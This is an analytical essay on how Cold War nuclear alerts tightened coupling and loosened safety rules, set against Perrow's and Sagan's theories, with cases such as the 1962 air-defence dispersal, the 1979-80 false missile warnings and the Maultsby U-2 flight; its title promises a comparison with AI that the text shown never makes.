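# How raising nuclear alert levels creates new ways for accidents to happen, and whether AI under pressure follows the same pattern

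## Nuclear alerts and the theory of normal accidents

A nuclear alert is an order that raises the readiness of a state's nuclear forces to fight. On an ordinary day, most of the force is set up for training, repair and safekeeping. Crews take leave, mechanics take aircraft apart, and officers keep launch keys in safes. Under an alert, the crews return, mechanics fuel and load the bombers, and officers take out the launch keys. American leaders raised alert levels almost routinely from the Berlin crisis of 1948 to the Korean crisis of the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), a study of declassified military records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this change is itself a hazard, because a force on alert can have accidents that it could not have in peacetime.

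### Why states put their forces on alert

One reason to raise alert levels is to help bombers survive an attack. One attack could destroy all the bombers parked at a single base, so commanders practise dispersal, moving aircraft from their home bases to other airfields. They may also order an airborne alert, keeping some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. These measures also help deter an attack, because an enemy who cannot destroy the force on the ground has less to gain by striking first.

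Leaders also use alerts to send messages. On the night of 24 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and a small group of advisers put American forces worldwide on a higher alert because they feared that Soviet troops were about to land in Egypt. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*, Kissinger wanted a dramatic gesture. The troops never came, but it is doubtful that the alert stopped them. *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) calls the Soviet message that raised this fear a bluff and the American order an overreaction.

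In October 1969, President Richard Nixon secretly raised the readiness of nuclear forces, hoping that a worried Moscow would put pressure on North Vietnam. General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services), wrote in a memorandum that month that the measures were to be "discernible to the Soviets but not threatening". By the end, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force command that ran the nuclear bombers and land-based long-range missiles from 1946 to 1992, was flying nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a time. Moscow gave no help over Vietnam. Although the alert was only meant as a signal, the crews ran much the same physical risks as in a real war scare, because their aircraft had to carry the same load through the same weather.

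### Always and never

Political leaders ask two things of the officers who hold nuclear weapons. The weapons must always work when the order comes, even after a nuclear attack on the country, and they must never explode by accident or be used without authority. Peter Feaver, another political scientist, called these demands the always/never dilemma. Sagan took up the phrase and wrote in *The Limits of Safety* that the US commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

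The conflict between preventing unintended use and keeping weapons ready affects ordinary choices. A coded lock that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one if the code fails to arrive. A bomb in a storage bunker is safe from a fire on the runway, but it is no use to a crew that has fifteen minutes to take off. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote that the two sets of requirements "clashed, especially in crisis circumstances". *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) applies this judgement to any nuclear rivalry. In peacetime a state can favour prevention, but ordering an alert shifts the priority towards readiness. Few people would dispute this. The disagreement is about how much safety is lost in that shift and whether good management can restore it.

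### The DEFCON system

Until 1959 each American command had its own scale of readiness, and planners feared that one headquarters would misread another's in an emergency. Mix-ups during a joint air-defence exercise called Top Hand spurred them to act. On 25 August 1959 the Joint Chiefs approved a uniform scale of Defense Readiness Conditions, or DEFCONs, which took effect on 1 November. A lower number means a higher alert. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) reprints the Joint Chiefs' definitions, which are much vaguer than readers might expect for such a famous scale.

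| Level | Exercise name | The Joint Chiefs' definition, in short | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal posture, which forces can sustain indefinitely while they train and re-equip | Ordinary peacetime |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Closer intelligence watch and continuing analysis of the area of tension | SAC's usual level for much of the Cold War |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Parts of the force go above normal readiness | Most or all US forces in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001; forces in Korea in 1976 |
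| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum, with some deployments and civil measures | SAC in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962; the battleship *Wisconsin* in January 1991 |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Highest preparedness to carry out war plans | None |

The commands' own plans set out what a missile crew does at each DEFCON level, and the order from Washington instructs the commands to carry out those plans. The order therefore triggers every action in the plans, including any that the person giving it doesn't want. Blair told Smithsonian magazine that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials chose DEFCON 3 as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of US bases. The same order put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, which was no help against hijacked airliners. Readiness can also rise without a change of DEFCON. In 1969 the commands had instructions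 to reach the highest readiness they could at the existing level.

Under the emergency procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979), formal authority to order an alert runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders of the major commands. In practice, alerts have been ordered at various levels. Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, ordered the first DEFCON 3 in May 1960, after a summit with the Soviet Union collapsed in Paris. Nixon took no part in the 1973 decision to raise the alert level. At least a dozen alerts have been limited to one region or force, and commanders imposed some of them on their own units. North American Air Defense Command, a joint command of the United States and Canada, had to answer to two governments. At first it kept its own alert scale and converted between that and the new DEFCON scale.

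Commands can also be at different alert levels at the same time. In October 1962 SAC went to DEFCON 2 while most other commands stayed at DEFCON 3. After the 1973 alert, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*, SAC and the continental air defence command returned to normal on 26 October, European Command on 31 October, and the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean on 17 November.

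High alert levels also wear forces down. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) recommended relaxing the Cuban alert that November, they cited the forces' need for maintenance and the hardship for personnel. Only DEFCON 5 is defined as a level that forces can sustain indefinitely.

### Perrow's two dimensions

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He published it in 1984 and later condensed it into an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. The entry begins with the premise that any part of a system can fail, whether it is the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers know this and build in backups and alarms. Perrow wanted to know which systems would defeat their own backups, and he thought this depended on two properties.

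A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. This complexity is high when components sit close together, serve several functions or form feedback loops, and when operators have to infer what is going on from indirect readings. It is high in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another, and low on an assembly line, where a fault at one station holds up the next and everybody can see why.

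In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. Operators cannot delay or reorder the steps, and the only substitutes are those that designers provided in advance. A system can be tightly coupled but simple, like a dam, or complex but loosely coupled, like a university, where a colleague can take the class when a lecturer falls ill.

Three Mile Island had both properties. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves on their lines shut. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open, but a lamp on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the staff could have easily handled any one of them alone. The operators could not make sense of the failures in combination, and they made matters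 worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do. More than half the core melted. In Perrow's account, all of it might have melted if a newcomer to the control room had not seen the problem about two hours in.

Perrow thinks such accidents are unavoidable partly because complex systems can fail in more combinations than anyone can rehearse. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible combinations of three. Almost all of them are harmless or will never occur, but some dangerous ones stay unknown until they happen. Tight coupling then removes the time an operator might have had to work out what was wrong. If the chance of such an accident is *p* every year, and *p* is above zero, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. At one chance in a thousand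 per year, it is about 10 per cent over a century.

"Normal" here means built into the system, not frequent, and Perrow expected these accidents to be rare. This makes the theory hard to refute, since forty years without one at a plant is consistent with a small *p*. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies his ideas to aviation, argues that Perrow's own wording overstates the theory, because the two properties produce accidents only when something breaks first. Perrow allows for this when he writes about production pressure, the push for more output or speed. His purest cases occur without it, but he holds that it multiplies the small failures that can then combine.

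In Perrow's theory, tight coupling and complexity also call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. Complexity calls for decentralised control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow saw no good way to have both. Nuclear forces seem to need both badly, because the authority to launch belongs at the very top, while the first person to notice that a warning looks wrong may well be a junior officer at a screen.

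Perrow placed nuclear weapons accidents in the complex and tightly coupled corner of his chart, along with nuclear power plants. He relied on judgement, because neither complexity nor coupling has a unit of measurement. Paul Bracken, a scholar of military command, had reached a similar view of the weapons by a different route. The New York Review of Books quotes him calling the "shift from loose to tight coupling" the greatest single change in nuclear forces in twenty years. By coupling, Bracken meant the links between warning and response, or how quickly alarming news leads to action.

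### The rival prediction

High reliability theory holds that well-run organisations can operate hazardous systems almost without accidents. Proponents such as Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte studied what organisations with good safety records had in common. *High reliability organizations* (2019), drawing on Sagan's comparison of the theories, lists leaders who put safety first and say so, redundant channels of communication and decision, authority for the people nearest the danger, a strong shared culture, constant training, and a habit of learning from accidents and near misses. The two schools interpret some of the same facts in opposite ways. High reliability theorists think a second backup makes a system safer, while Perrow's followers think that it adds another part that can interact with the rest, and that it tempts people to take risks. Applied to nuclear forces, high reliability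 theory suggests that an alert need not be more dangerous than peacetime and could even be safer, because more people are on duty, senior officers are watching, and everyone knows the stakes.

### Sagan's thesis

Sagan set out to discover which theory better described the US nuclear forces, which he chose because they were a hard test of Perrow's theory. If any organisation could prevent normal accidents through good management, the nuclear forces should have been able to. Avoiding an accidental nuclear war had the highest political priority, and money was plentiful. The commands selected their people, isolated them from civilian life, trained them constantly and disciplined them strictly. The generals also had a personal stake in safety, since they too would have died in a nuclear war. Dangerous failures at SAC would therefore be much harder to blame on a lack of effort than an accident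 at a chemical company.

Sagan's evidence came from archives that his publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as formerly classified. His chapters cover the safety of nuclear weapons during the Cuban missile crisis, intelligence and warning in the same weeks, the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, Greenland, and how much the commands learned from their mishaps. Officers have reasons to leave embarrassing events out of the records, so there may have been more close calls than the archives show. But a crisis also produces far more records than a quiet month. SAC wrote a special history of its operations in the Cuban crisis, for example, and uneventful months get no such history. Uneven record-keeping alone could account for some of the apparent difference in close calls between alerts and peacetime.

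Sagan applied Perrow's two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, to the raising of alert levels. An alert brings more weapons, people and units into contact, which adds to interactive complexity. It also cuts the time between a signal and the response to it, which tightens coupling. Sagan therefore expected an alert to produce serious failures that nobody had foreseen, even under leaders determined to prevent them. He also added two points about organisations to Perrow's structural account, as Perrow acknowledged. People in organisations can attend to only so much at once, and groups within them pursue their own interests, which can take priority over safety.

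Sagan thought the commands had done better than anyone could reasonably have expected, and that the problems he found "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence. He did not say that any given alert would probably end in war. His claim is more useful than Perrow's general one because it compares the same organisation at different alert levels. The weapons, the training and many of the people stay the same from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 2, so if the kinds of failure change, the alert is the most likely cause. The thesis consists of three claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

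*Alerts tighten coupling.* When the October 1973 alert order reached Blair in an underground launch centre in Montana, he and his fellow officer took their launch keys and authentication cards out of their safes and laid them on the console. The items stayed there for the whole alert, through every change of shift. Blair later explained that this saved a little time and guarded against an officer forgetting the combination to his padlock. It also removed the short pause that opening the safes had added to the launch sequence. The claim that alerts tighten coupling would be wrong if commanders could raise readiness without shortening the time available to catch a mistake.

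*Alerts loosen safeguards.* A safeguard is any device, rule or procedure that must fail or be bypassed before a fault becomes an accident. Blair's padlock was one, but it also added a few seconds' delay as well as keeping unauthorised people from the key, so a single action can support both this claim and the one about time. The claims are still different, because a crew can have less time with every rule intact. Safeguards are sometimes loosened as official policy. In 1959 North American Air Defense Command complained that the Joint Chiefs' rules on flying nuclear-armed interceptors were too strict for Alaska, where warning time was short. That December the Joint Chiefs permitted such flights there under conditions of increased readiness.

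*Alerts create failure modes that are absent in peacetime.* This is the boldest of the claims, so it needs a strict definition. An alert-created pathway is a sequence of events that leads to an accident and includes at least one step requiring a condition the alert created. A crash on a routine training flight would not qualify just because it happened during a crisis.

Ed MacNeil's account of the 1973 alert shows how such a pathway can begin. MacNeil flew an FB-111A bomber from Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire. At seven in the morning he and his navigator received the folders that held their secret war orders. Until their bomber was formally on alert, with base security guarding it, nobody could hold a folder without a second officer present. Because the FB-111A had a crew of two, each man had to keep the other in sight all day, and neither could sleep. They had slept less than two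 hours in the previous 36. If the crisis had worsened, they would next have dispersed to another airfield, in weather close to the minimum for flying and in an aircraft heavier than MacNeil had ever flown.

There was no accident. The bomber was ready by half past six that evening, security took over the folders, and MacNeil went to bed. But the alert had caused the crew's lack of sleep, the heavy load and the likely night flight, and the rule that kept the men awake was a safety rule that worked as intended. Sagan found the most such cases in October 1962. *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) recounts one from his book, in which a test missile took off on schedule from a California base where crews were arming the missiles around it for war.

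## How higher readiness removes time and slack

Perrow's definition of tight coupling covers both time and slack, and an alert can use up either. Time is the minutes between a signal and the action that follows it, and slack is the spare crews, idle aircraft and free maintenance hours that let a unit absorb a fault. Air Defense Command (ADC), the US Air Force command that ran the fighter-interceptors and radars defending North America, left unusually full records of how both changed in October 1962. Its historians were interviewing officers within days of the alert order. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis, October-December 1962*, by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, follows the order through the command's regional divisions and includes many complaints.

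### The alert of 22 October 1962

On an ordinary day that year, an interceptor squadron kept two conventionally armed aircraft ready to take off within five minutes to identify unknown aircraft. About a third of its aircraft stood by with nuclear weapons at fifteen minutes' notice, and the rest were available for training and repair. The new Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars could give roughly fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack, so the crews on fifteen minutes' notice had almost no margin even in peacetime. In a test at Selfridge Air Force Base in Michigan that July, just getting all the pilots strapped in took the full fifteen minutes.

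Continental Air Defense Command, the American part of North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), sent the alert order in the early afternoon of 22 October, before President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The times below are Washington times, and some are ranges because the divisions recorded them differently.

| When | Order | Slack lost or regained |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October, 1:33 to 2:30 p.m. | Arm all available interceptors and put them on five-minute status (western divisions kept most at fifteen) | No working aircraft left over for training or routine repair |
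| 3:00 to 3:39 p.m. | Disperse 161 interceptors to 16 other airfields | Mechanics, spare parts and guards no longer all in one place |
| 7:00 p.m. | DEFCON 3 for US forces worldwide | Leave, off-duty shifts and routine radar maintenance |
| 23 October | Ease the interceptors' status by one step | Some aircraft return to longer notice |
| 3 November | Ease it by another step | More aircraft free for training |
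| 17 November | Bring the dispersed aircraft home | Squadrons reunite with their workshops |
| 27 November | DEFCON 5 (3 December for the division covering Florida) | Normal routine |

On the first afternoon, the staff could not keep up with events. In California the first interceptors to disperse took off at 12:59 local time, 23 minutes before the division had fully staffed its command post. The division's own fighter specialists learned of the launch when they heard F-101s "booming off the runway", and they wondered whether the radars had picked up incoming missiles. In the Pacific Northwest, the director of operations thought the order must be a mistake, because it sent nuclear-armed aircraft into the air at a peacetime DEFCON. Within about five minutes of the first call, his headquarters had phoned back to check that the order was genuine, heard the same instruction again and passed it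 to the squadrons, with no time to learn the reason for it.

For most of the western aircraft, the notice stayed at fifteen minutes during the alert. A third of the force already met that notice in peacetime, but now every working aircraft had to.

### What the alert used up

Commanders called people back to duty and, as McMullen and colleagues put it, "the slack was taken up throughout the command". Canada did not join the alert for two days, so Canadian officers had to stop working in the joint control centres. The region around the Great Lakes had posts for 101 Canadians, including its second-in-command. In the Pacific Northwest, some of the Americans covering for Canadians practically lived in the centres until 24 October. Guarding nuclear-armed aircraft at extra airfields also took more military police than ADC had. Commanders assigned other airmen to guard duty, including mechanics,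 just when the aircraft needed more repairs.

Radar stations in the Pacific Northwest cancelled all preventive maintenance on the first day of the alert. After a week their division saw its equipment degrading and began letting stations run on one channel while they repaired the other. On 6 November ADC told every division that repairs taking an hour or less should generally go ahead. Emergency generators were a bigger worry because ADC had forbidden major overhauls, and staff in California expected the machines to break down if the alert went on much longer. Yet the northwestern division had fewer unplanned radar outages during the alert than in normal times. Five weeks was evidently short enough for the stations to get by with postponed maintenance.

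The aircraft did worse, at least in some squadrons. The 498th squadron sent part of its force from Spokane to Paine Field, near Seattle. It missed 60 of 195 attempted interceptions in the 20 days before the alert and 55 of 130 in the 20 days after, so its success rate fell from 69 to 58 per cent. (Its commanders reported the earlier rate as 75 per cent, which does not match their own counts.) Equipment faults accounted for 60 per cent of the misses before the alert and 73 per cent afterwards. Flights aborted on the ground rose from none before the alert to 15 in the 20 days after it. The 318th squadron also sent aircraft to Paine Field and saw no appreciable change, but it went home in less than two weeks. This suggests that long separation from workshops and spares did more harm than the alert level itself.

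ADC wanted 60 interceptors from four squadrons in Florida, but the average number on hand fell from 49 in the first week to 35 in the last twelve days before 23 November. Pilots had less time to train, and on 1 November the northwestern division warned that their skills would deteriorate within weeks. An officer in California said the plans all assumed that the alert would soon end or that war would begin, and added, "You can't maintain a DEFCON 2 for a 60-day period."

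In Perrow's theory, accidents begin with small failures that combine. A missed practice interception is a small failure, not an accident in itself, but the 498th was having more of these failures while its mechanics had less chance to catch up.

### Strategic Air Command at DEFCON 2

SAC went further than ADC. By 24 October it was at DEFCON 2, with 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready for use against Soviet targets, according to Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*. Most of the bombers waited on the ground, but 65 were in the air with nuclear weapons at any time. SAC maintained this high alert until 24 November. Each loaded bomber was unavailable for training or overhaul, and keeping 65 in the air around the clock used relief crews who would otherwise have been in reserve.

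Commanders could still call the bombers back. Under a procedure called positive control, bombers launched on warning flew to holding points near the Arctic and turned for home unless they received a further order to attack. Ballistic missiles had no such stage because nobody could recall one after launch, as Burr (2001) explains in *Launch on Warning*. Most of the missiles in 1962 were liquid-fuelled Atlases and Titans, which could take up to fifteen minutes to fire. The solid-fuelled Minuteman, then just entering service, could launch in seconds. Raising the alert level put more missiles one order away from launch.

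Officials disagreed about whether the warning time was long enough for such a decision. In 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever launch missiles based on a warning system alone. A year later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send the order, and launch all the alert bombers and some of the Atlas missiles. Burr doubts that this was feasible.

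### Bracken's account of coupling

The October 1962 alert began with a decision in Washington, but Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, is more concerned with signals from radars and computers that set forces moving before any leader has made a decision. He traces the danger to the way the superpowers joined their warning systems to the command of their weapons. A conventional army can be loosely linked because it can lose one part and fight on with the rest, but in a nuclear war a single submarine near the coast might destroy much of the bomber fleet or kill the national leadership. Nuclear commanders therefore try to manage every small threat through central direction, immediate warning and prearranged reactions. These links can spread a small disturbance in one part of the force through all of it.

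Bracken, like Perrow, worries about several events happening at once. He does not expect a single broken part to start a war when there is no crisis, and he thinks the growth of cross-checks had made this much less likely than it was 25 years earlier.

Bracken's example is the night of 5 November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt and an uprising was under way in Hungary. Reports came in of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort bringing Syria's president home, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. But the reports looked connected because they arrived together during a crisis. General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared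 that they might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes. The episode is better evidence of misreading than of a runaway reaction, since the only military response in Bracken's account is a reported alert by the Turkish air force.

Bracken writes that an alert removes some or all of the checks that normally limit such overreactions: "That, after all, is what it means to go on alert." This is closer to a definition than a finding, and ADC's records support it only in part. Its commanders cut training, maintenance and rest, but they also added checks. On the East Coast, Major General Henry Viccellio kept for himself the decisions to declare an aircraft hostile before fighting had begun and to use nuclear weapons against it. He or one of three senior colleagues was always on duty. A pilot who met a suspect aircraft had to try to guide it to an airfield, then fire where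 its pilot was sure to see, and then report to the region commander before destroying it. High reliability theorists would expect this kind of added supervision in a crisis.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The best-documented disturbances of the kind Bracken describes began in NORAD's computers. On 9 November 1979, warning displays at NORAD headquarters in Colorado, SAC headquarters and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada. The president's airborne command post, a converted airliner from which he could direct a nuclear war, took off without him. Bracken adds that missile and submarine bases across the country moved to a higher level of alert.

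The attack was a simulation. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) point to test software, whose simulated attack somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and Bracken also blames an operator. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote four months later that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

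Hartinger also wrote that "stringent safeguards" now prevented a repetition, but on 3 June 1980 a different fault produced a similar result. NORAD's computers routinely sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000. Some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, although they later could not make it fail again. SAC's crews ran to their bombers and started the engines. According to Bracken, they readied about a hundred B-52s for take-off. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. The Pacific commander's took off from Hawaii even though officers had already judged the warning false, and it stayed up for several hours.

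Three days later the fault recurred. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some SAC crews again started their engines, while the president's aircraft did not move.

On each occasion people stopped the reaction by checking the computer's warning against other evidence. In November 1979, NORAD officers thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false, and other warning systems showed no launches. In June 1980 the satellites and radars again showed nothing unusual. Redundancy worked as high reliability theory predicts, because the sensors did not depend on the chip that had failed. The military also showed signs of learning. No fighters took off in June 1980. Afterwards the military set up a separate computer for tests and required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond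 basic precautions. By Bracken's count, NORAD and other commands dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982.

The two episodes show that the coupling was real, because a fault in one computer system moved aircraft thousands of miles away within minutes. But both happened in peacetime, so they can't tell us how a force on alert would have behaved. The National Security Archive cites Sagan's view that officials would have been jumpier if the warnings had come during a serious confrontation, or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, assured President Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", because people stood between the computers and the weapons. Sagan's view seems more plausible for a crisis, because an officer with good reason to expect war should give the same warning more weight, and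 so needs stronger evidence to dismiss it. But this is an inference from how people reason, and neither episode tested it.

### Checking a warning against the clock

A simple formula shows why a shorter deadline can matter so much. Suppose that checking a warning takes an average time *m*, and that the force must react within a time *T*. Suppose also that an unfinished check is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already run. Then the chance that it is still unfinished at the deadline is

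P = e^(−*T*/*m*)

If *m* is 3 minutes and *T* is 12 minutes, the chance of an unfinished check is about 2 per cent. Cutting *T* to 6 minutes raises it to about 14 per cent, roughly seven times as high.

These numbers are invented, and real checking times may not follow this curve. If every check took exactly three minutes, cutting the available time from 12 minutes to 6 would make no difference. If most checks were quick but a few took much longer, as they might with a fault that engineers cannot reproduce, the risk could be well above 2 per cent even with 12 minutes.

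Two memoranda by Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, record the timing of two missile warnings. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, describes a conference call one June afternoon about a possible missile attack. The call began at 4:42 and ended at 4:49, when NORAD found a computer mistake. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, recounts a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. One of three West Coast radars had reported a missile from a submarine, and Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". A seven-minute check like the one in 1978 would have taken too long. Even so, the
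 warning did not escalate while the check was unfinished. The duty officer in the Pentagon should technically have brought the defense secretary and other senior officials into the call, but he held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

It is less obvious that raising the alert level shortens *T*, since an alert does not change how fast a missile flies. If radar gives fifteen minutes' warning and the bombers need fifteen minutes to take off, their commander has no time to check the warning. If the bombers need only five, the commander can wait ten minutes for a second radar. The crews have less time to question an order, but the commander has more time before giving it. Higher readiness can therefore loosen the coupling at the top of a force while tightening it at the bottom, if the commander uses the extra minutes to wait.

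SAC raised the readiness of its bombers while it was still checking whether a warning was real. Brown told Carter that any missile warning, true or false, would lead SAC to take this step. That was defensible, because crews can switch engines off again and a bomber that is ready to go can wait a little longer. The same reasoning fails for missiles. According to Burr, the US war plan gained a specific option to launch on warning in 1979. Blair argued that such planning weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened before firing back.

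## How safety rules are relaxed or bypassed

Confirming an attack before firing back is a safeguard that takes time. Other safeguards are rules about handling weapons, such as who may carry them, in which aircraft and from which airfields. An alert can weaken these rules even when nobody is short of time. Some were written for peacetime, so they end automatically at a certain DEFCON. Commanders waive others by order. Sometimes people at a base bypass a safeguard because they cannot do what headquarters wants while it is in place. All three happened in American forces within a week in October 1962.

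### Rules that lapse at a set alert level

The Texas Towers were two radar platforms off the Atlantic coast, each with a crew of about 80. Normally the crews' safety came before air defence, and everyone left when a bad enough storm approached. But at DEFCON 3 or a higher alert level, ADC required the crews to stay unless a tropical storm or a hurricane was coming. McMullen and colleagues report that waves in the autumn gales were so high on 16 November that two generals cut each crew to seven men. Some of the others returned to one tower on 18 November but left two days later because inspectors had found severe erosion around its legs. In the meantime, ADC had amended its plan so that this requirement began only at DEFCON 2.

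An advantage of this kind of relaxation is that planners considered it beforehand and wrote it down. But they had to decide without knowing the circumstances in which the exception would apply. The DEFCON is set according to the danger of war, so the sea could be calm or rough when the exception takes effect.

The Air Force's rules on flying nuclear-armed interceptors also loosened as alert levels rose. ADC's fighters had two types of nuclear weapon, the unguided MB-1 rocket and the GAR-11, a version of the guided Falcon missile. Pilots could not fly with the GAR-11 before DEFCON 3, or with the MB-1 before DEFCON 1. The Joint Chiefs' permission for Alaska also depended on increased readiness. ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* reports that when the F-102 squadron at Galena, west of Fairbanks, went to DEFCON 3, nuclear Falcons replaced the conventional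 weapons on its aircraft.

Five days later, on 27 October, Captain Charles Maultsby took off from another Alaskan base in a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, to monitor Soviet nuclear tests. He lost his way and, according to HistoryNet, entered Soviet airspace over the Chukot Peninsula at 11:59 a.m. He realised how far off course he was when his radio picked up balalaika music and Russian voices. Soviet fighters took off from two bases with orders to shoot him down, and F-102s took off from Galena to escort him home.

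The F-102s carried nuclear weapons in case Soviet bombers attacked Alaska, but the squadron was now using the same aircraft to rescue a lost airman. If ArcticToday's account is right, an F-102 pilot who met the Soviet fighters would have had only nuclear missiles to fire. At peacetime readiness he would have had conventional ones. The alert had therefore created one of the conditions for a nuclear explosion near the Soviet border.

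The remaining safeguard was the pilot's own discipline. The F-102 had one seat, so no second crew member had to agree before the pilot fired. If Alaska followed the same regulation as the East Coast, the pilot needed permission from a senior commander on the ground, but that rule worked only if he obeyed it.

Four years earlier, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) had proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more sensors to keep a warhead from firing without authority. Fred Iklé worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. A lock on the missile would have kept working at every alert level, while the ban on flying with GAR-11s was designed to end at DEFCON 3.

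The evidence for this case is thinner than for the rest of the air-defence alert. The official investigation was still secret in 2008, so Vanity Fair reconstructed the flight from a few documents, interviews with U-2 pilots and SAC staff, and Maultsby's unpublished journals.

The Joint Chiefs knew in general terms that an alert would put nuclear weapons on Alaskan fighters, because they had approved such flights. But Defense Secretary McNamara had no chance to consider what this meant for Maultsby's rescue. According to the National Security Archive (2008), the Air Force tracked the U-2 by intercepting Soviet communications but did not tell him until the aircraft had left Soviet airspace.

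### Rules waived by order

On the afternoon of 22 October, before DEFCON 3 took effect, General John Gerhart of Continental Air Defense Command (CONAD) ordered the 161 interceptors dispersing in the rest of the United States to fly with their nuclear weapons aboard. McMullen and colleagues call it "the first such ordered flight in the history of the command". An officer in the Pacific Northwest thought the order must be a mistake, and it did conflict with the rules.

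In California the division's commander was away, so the decision fell to his deputy, Colonel John Weltman. Air Force rules reserved flights with MB-1 rockets for DEFCON 1, and CONAD's own directives made those rules binding until the declaration of an air defence emergency, the highest state of readiness. Weltman asked the regional headquarters for clarification and then let the aircraft go. Twenty-two fighters carrying 38 MB-1 rockets took off at around 1 p.m. Pacific time. Seven F-102s with GAR-11s left at 4:49 p.m., which the rules allowed because DEFCON 3 had come into force 49 minutes earlier.

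The first fighters also flew without safety pins in their weapons. The division's nuclear safety officer wrote afterwards that a pilot, "by an inadvertent act, would have been able to achieve the full nuclear detonation". He was describing what was physically possible, without claiming it was likely. But safety pins exist to prevent such slips, and the pilots were flying to unfamiliar airfields at short notice.

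Gerhart had strong reasons for the order. Many of the fighters shared bases with SAC's bombers or with command centres, which Soviet missiles would probably hit first. Most of the airfields they were going to had no nuclear weapons and nowhere to store them, so the fighters would have to bring their nuclear rockets or fight without them. He does seem to have weighed the choice of weapons, since he specified conventional ones for the squadrons he sent to Florida to guard against Cuba.

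#### Conditions at the dispersal fields

ADC had planned to equip its dispersal fields in stages, and in October 1962 it was still in the first stage. A field had to be able to refuel and relaunch a fighter within two hours of a missile warning. Storage for nuclear weapons was not planned until the third stage. The planners had assumed that aircraft would stay for a few hours, but most of this dispersal lasted almost four weeks.

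| Field | What was missing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Siskiyou County Airport, California | Navigation aids, fuel storage and shelter; the Air Force had little there except a runway and a converted dental van | Bad weather held seven F-102s there for two days after CONAD had agreed to their return |
| Williams Air Force Base, Arizona | Staff for round-the-clock work; civilian contractors worked a 40-hour week | Tower operators and guards went on to 12-hour shifts |
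| Hulman Field, Indiana | A sound runway; the existing one was 7,000 feet long and in poor condition | An F-106 landed in a strong cross-wind, its braking parachute failed, and it ran into the barrier |
| Volk Field, Wisconsin | Radar guidance for landings, adequate runway barriers, enough explosives-disposal staff | The hangar door was 18 inches too low for an F-106's tail, so crews worked in the open |
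| Alpena, Michigan | Adequate taxiway lighting, working snow ploughs | Crews marked the taxiways with flare pots |

The mild autumn helped, because the MB-1 rockets had to stay within a certain temperature range and crews had no good way to keep them warm on a parked aircraft. McMullen and colleagues thought that a dispersal lasting into winter would probably have jeopardized operations.

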